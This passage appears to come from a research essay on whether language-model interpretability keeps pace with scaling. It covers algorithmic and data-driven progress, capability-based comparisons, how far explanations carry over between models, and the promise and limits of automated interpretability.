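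### Why parameter counts may mislead

Most of the trends in this field relate internal structure to the number of parameters. Even if these trends are correct, they will be little help in predicting the internal structure of future models if those models improve mainly in other ways. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also expects capabilities to keep rising, perhaps faster, as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

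Better training data is one source of such gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined publicly known training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ in commercial models. The best-controlled studies of size use the Pythia models, which all learned from the same text. This isolates the effect of size, but it means these studies can't show the effect of better data, which may have contributed most to progress.

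Small experiments can also miss improvements in design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods bring little benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. Developers would have little reason to use such a design in small models, so studying a series of small models trained in the usual way would not show how it affects internal mechanisms.

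Researchers could plot their results against capability instead of size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale, even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, and doesn't assume how capability depends on training compute. Comparing circuit overlap or matched features with capability scores among models of the same size would show whether internal structure changes with capability. This comparison could not show what causes any change, because models with equal scores may have different training data and designs.

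Pretraining loss, the error in predicting ordinary text, is another candidate. Kaplan explains that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't cover what the model learns later, in reinforcement learning. That stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, and it could also change the model's mechanisms. For example, the "harmful request" features that Lindsey and colleagues describe seem to have formed during fine-tuning.

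Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. How hard a milestone was to reach would depend heavily on what it required. A company might be able to monitor a few shared representations reliably long before it could fully explain the same model.

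If progress comes mainly from algorithms and data, the share of explanations that carry over from one model to the next could matter more than growth in the number of mechanisms. Suppose two successive models each have 1,000 mechanisms, and each mechanism takes a day to explain. If 80 per cent of the explanations carry over, the second model takes 200 days to explain. If a new training method reorganises the model so that only 20 per cent carry over, it takes 800 days, even though the model is no larger. Ognev and colleagues were able to add a new model to a fixed dictionary, which suggests that much can carry over between models of similar size, at least at 1 to 2 billion parameters.

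### What automated analysis could change

All these estimates also assume that the effort needed to interpret each mechanism is fixed or rising, but AI systems could reduce it. Hubinger argued in 2019 that the final decline in interpretability in Olah's picture might occur only because the overseer is human. If AI assistance improved along with the models under study, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high point.

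In the slow case above, where the number of mechanisms grows as the 0.6th power of model size, cutting the effort needed to interpret each mechanism to a hundredth would let the same total effort cover a model about 2,150 times as large. In the fast case, it would cover a model about 66 times as large. After a single reduction, total effort would still grow with model size. To keep it constant, the effort per mechanism would have to keep falling as quickly as the number of new mechanisms rises.

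Not all of the work of interpreting models will shrink in this way. Testing an explanation usually means running the model many times with different parts switched off, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. Automated explanations also contain errors, as GPT-5.4's interpretations of neurons did in Dravid and colleagues' study. Even much better explanations could be unreliable in combination. If a behaviour depends on 20 mechanisms and each explanation has an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36 per cent. Researchers can check automated judgements against the human responses from the 2023 vision study.

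Automation should help most with work that people can specify precisely, such as finding the circuit for a known behaviour and testing it by ablation. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the same benchmark fifteen months later. Deciding which unfamiliar mechanism deserves attention is closer to choosing a goal, and Claude is still worse than people at that. If Lindsey and colleagues' forecast is right, these decisions will matter more as models improve.
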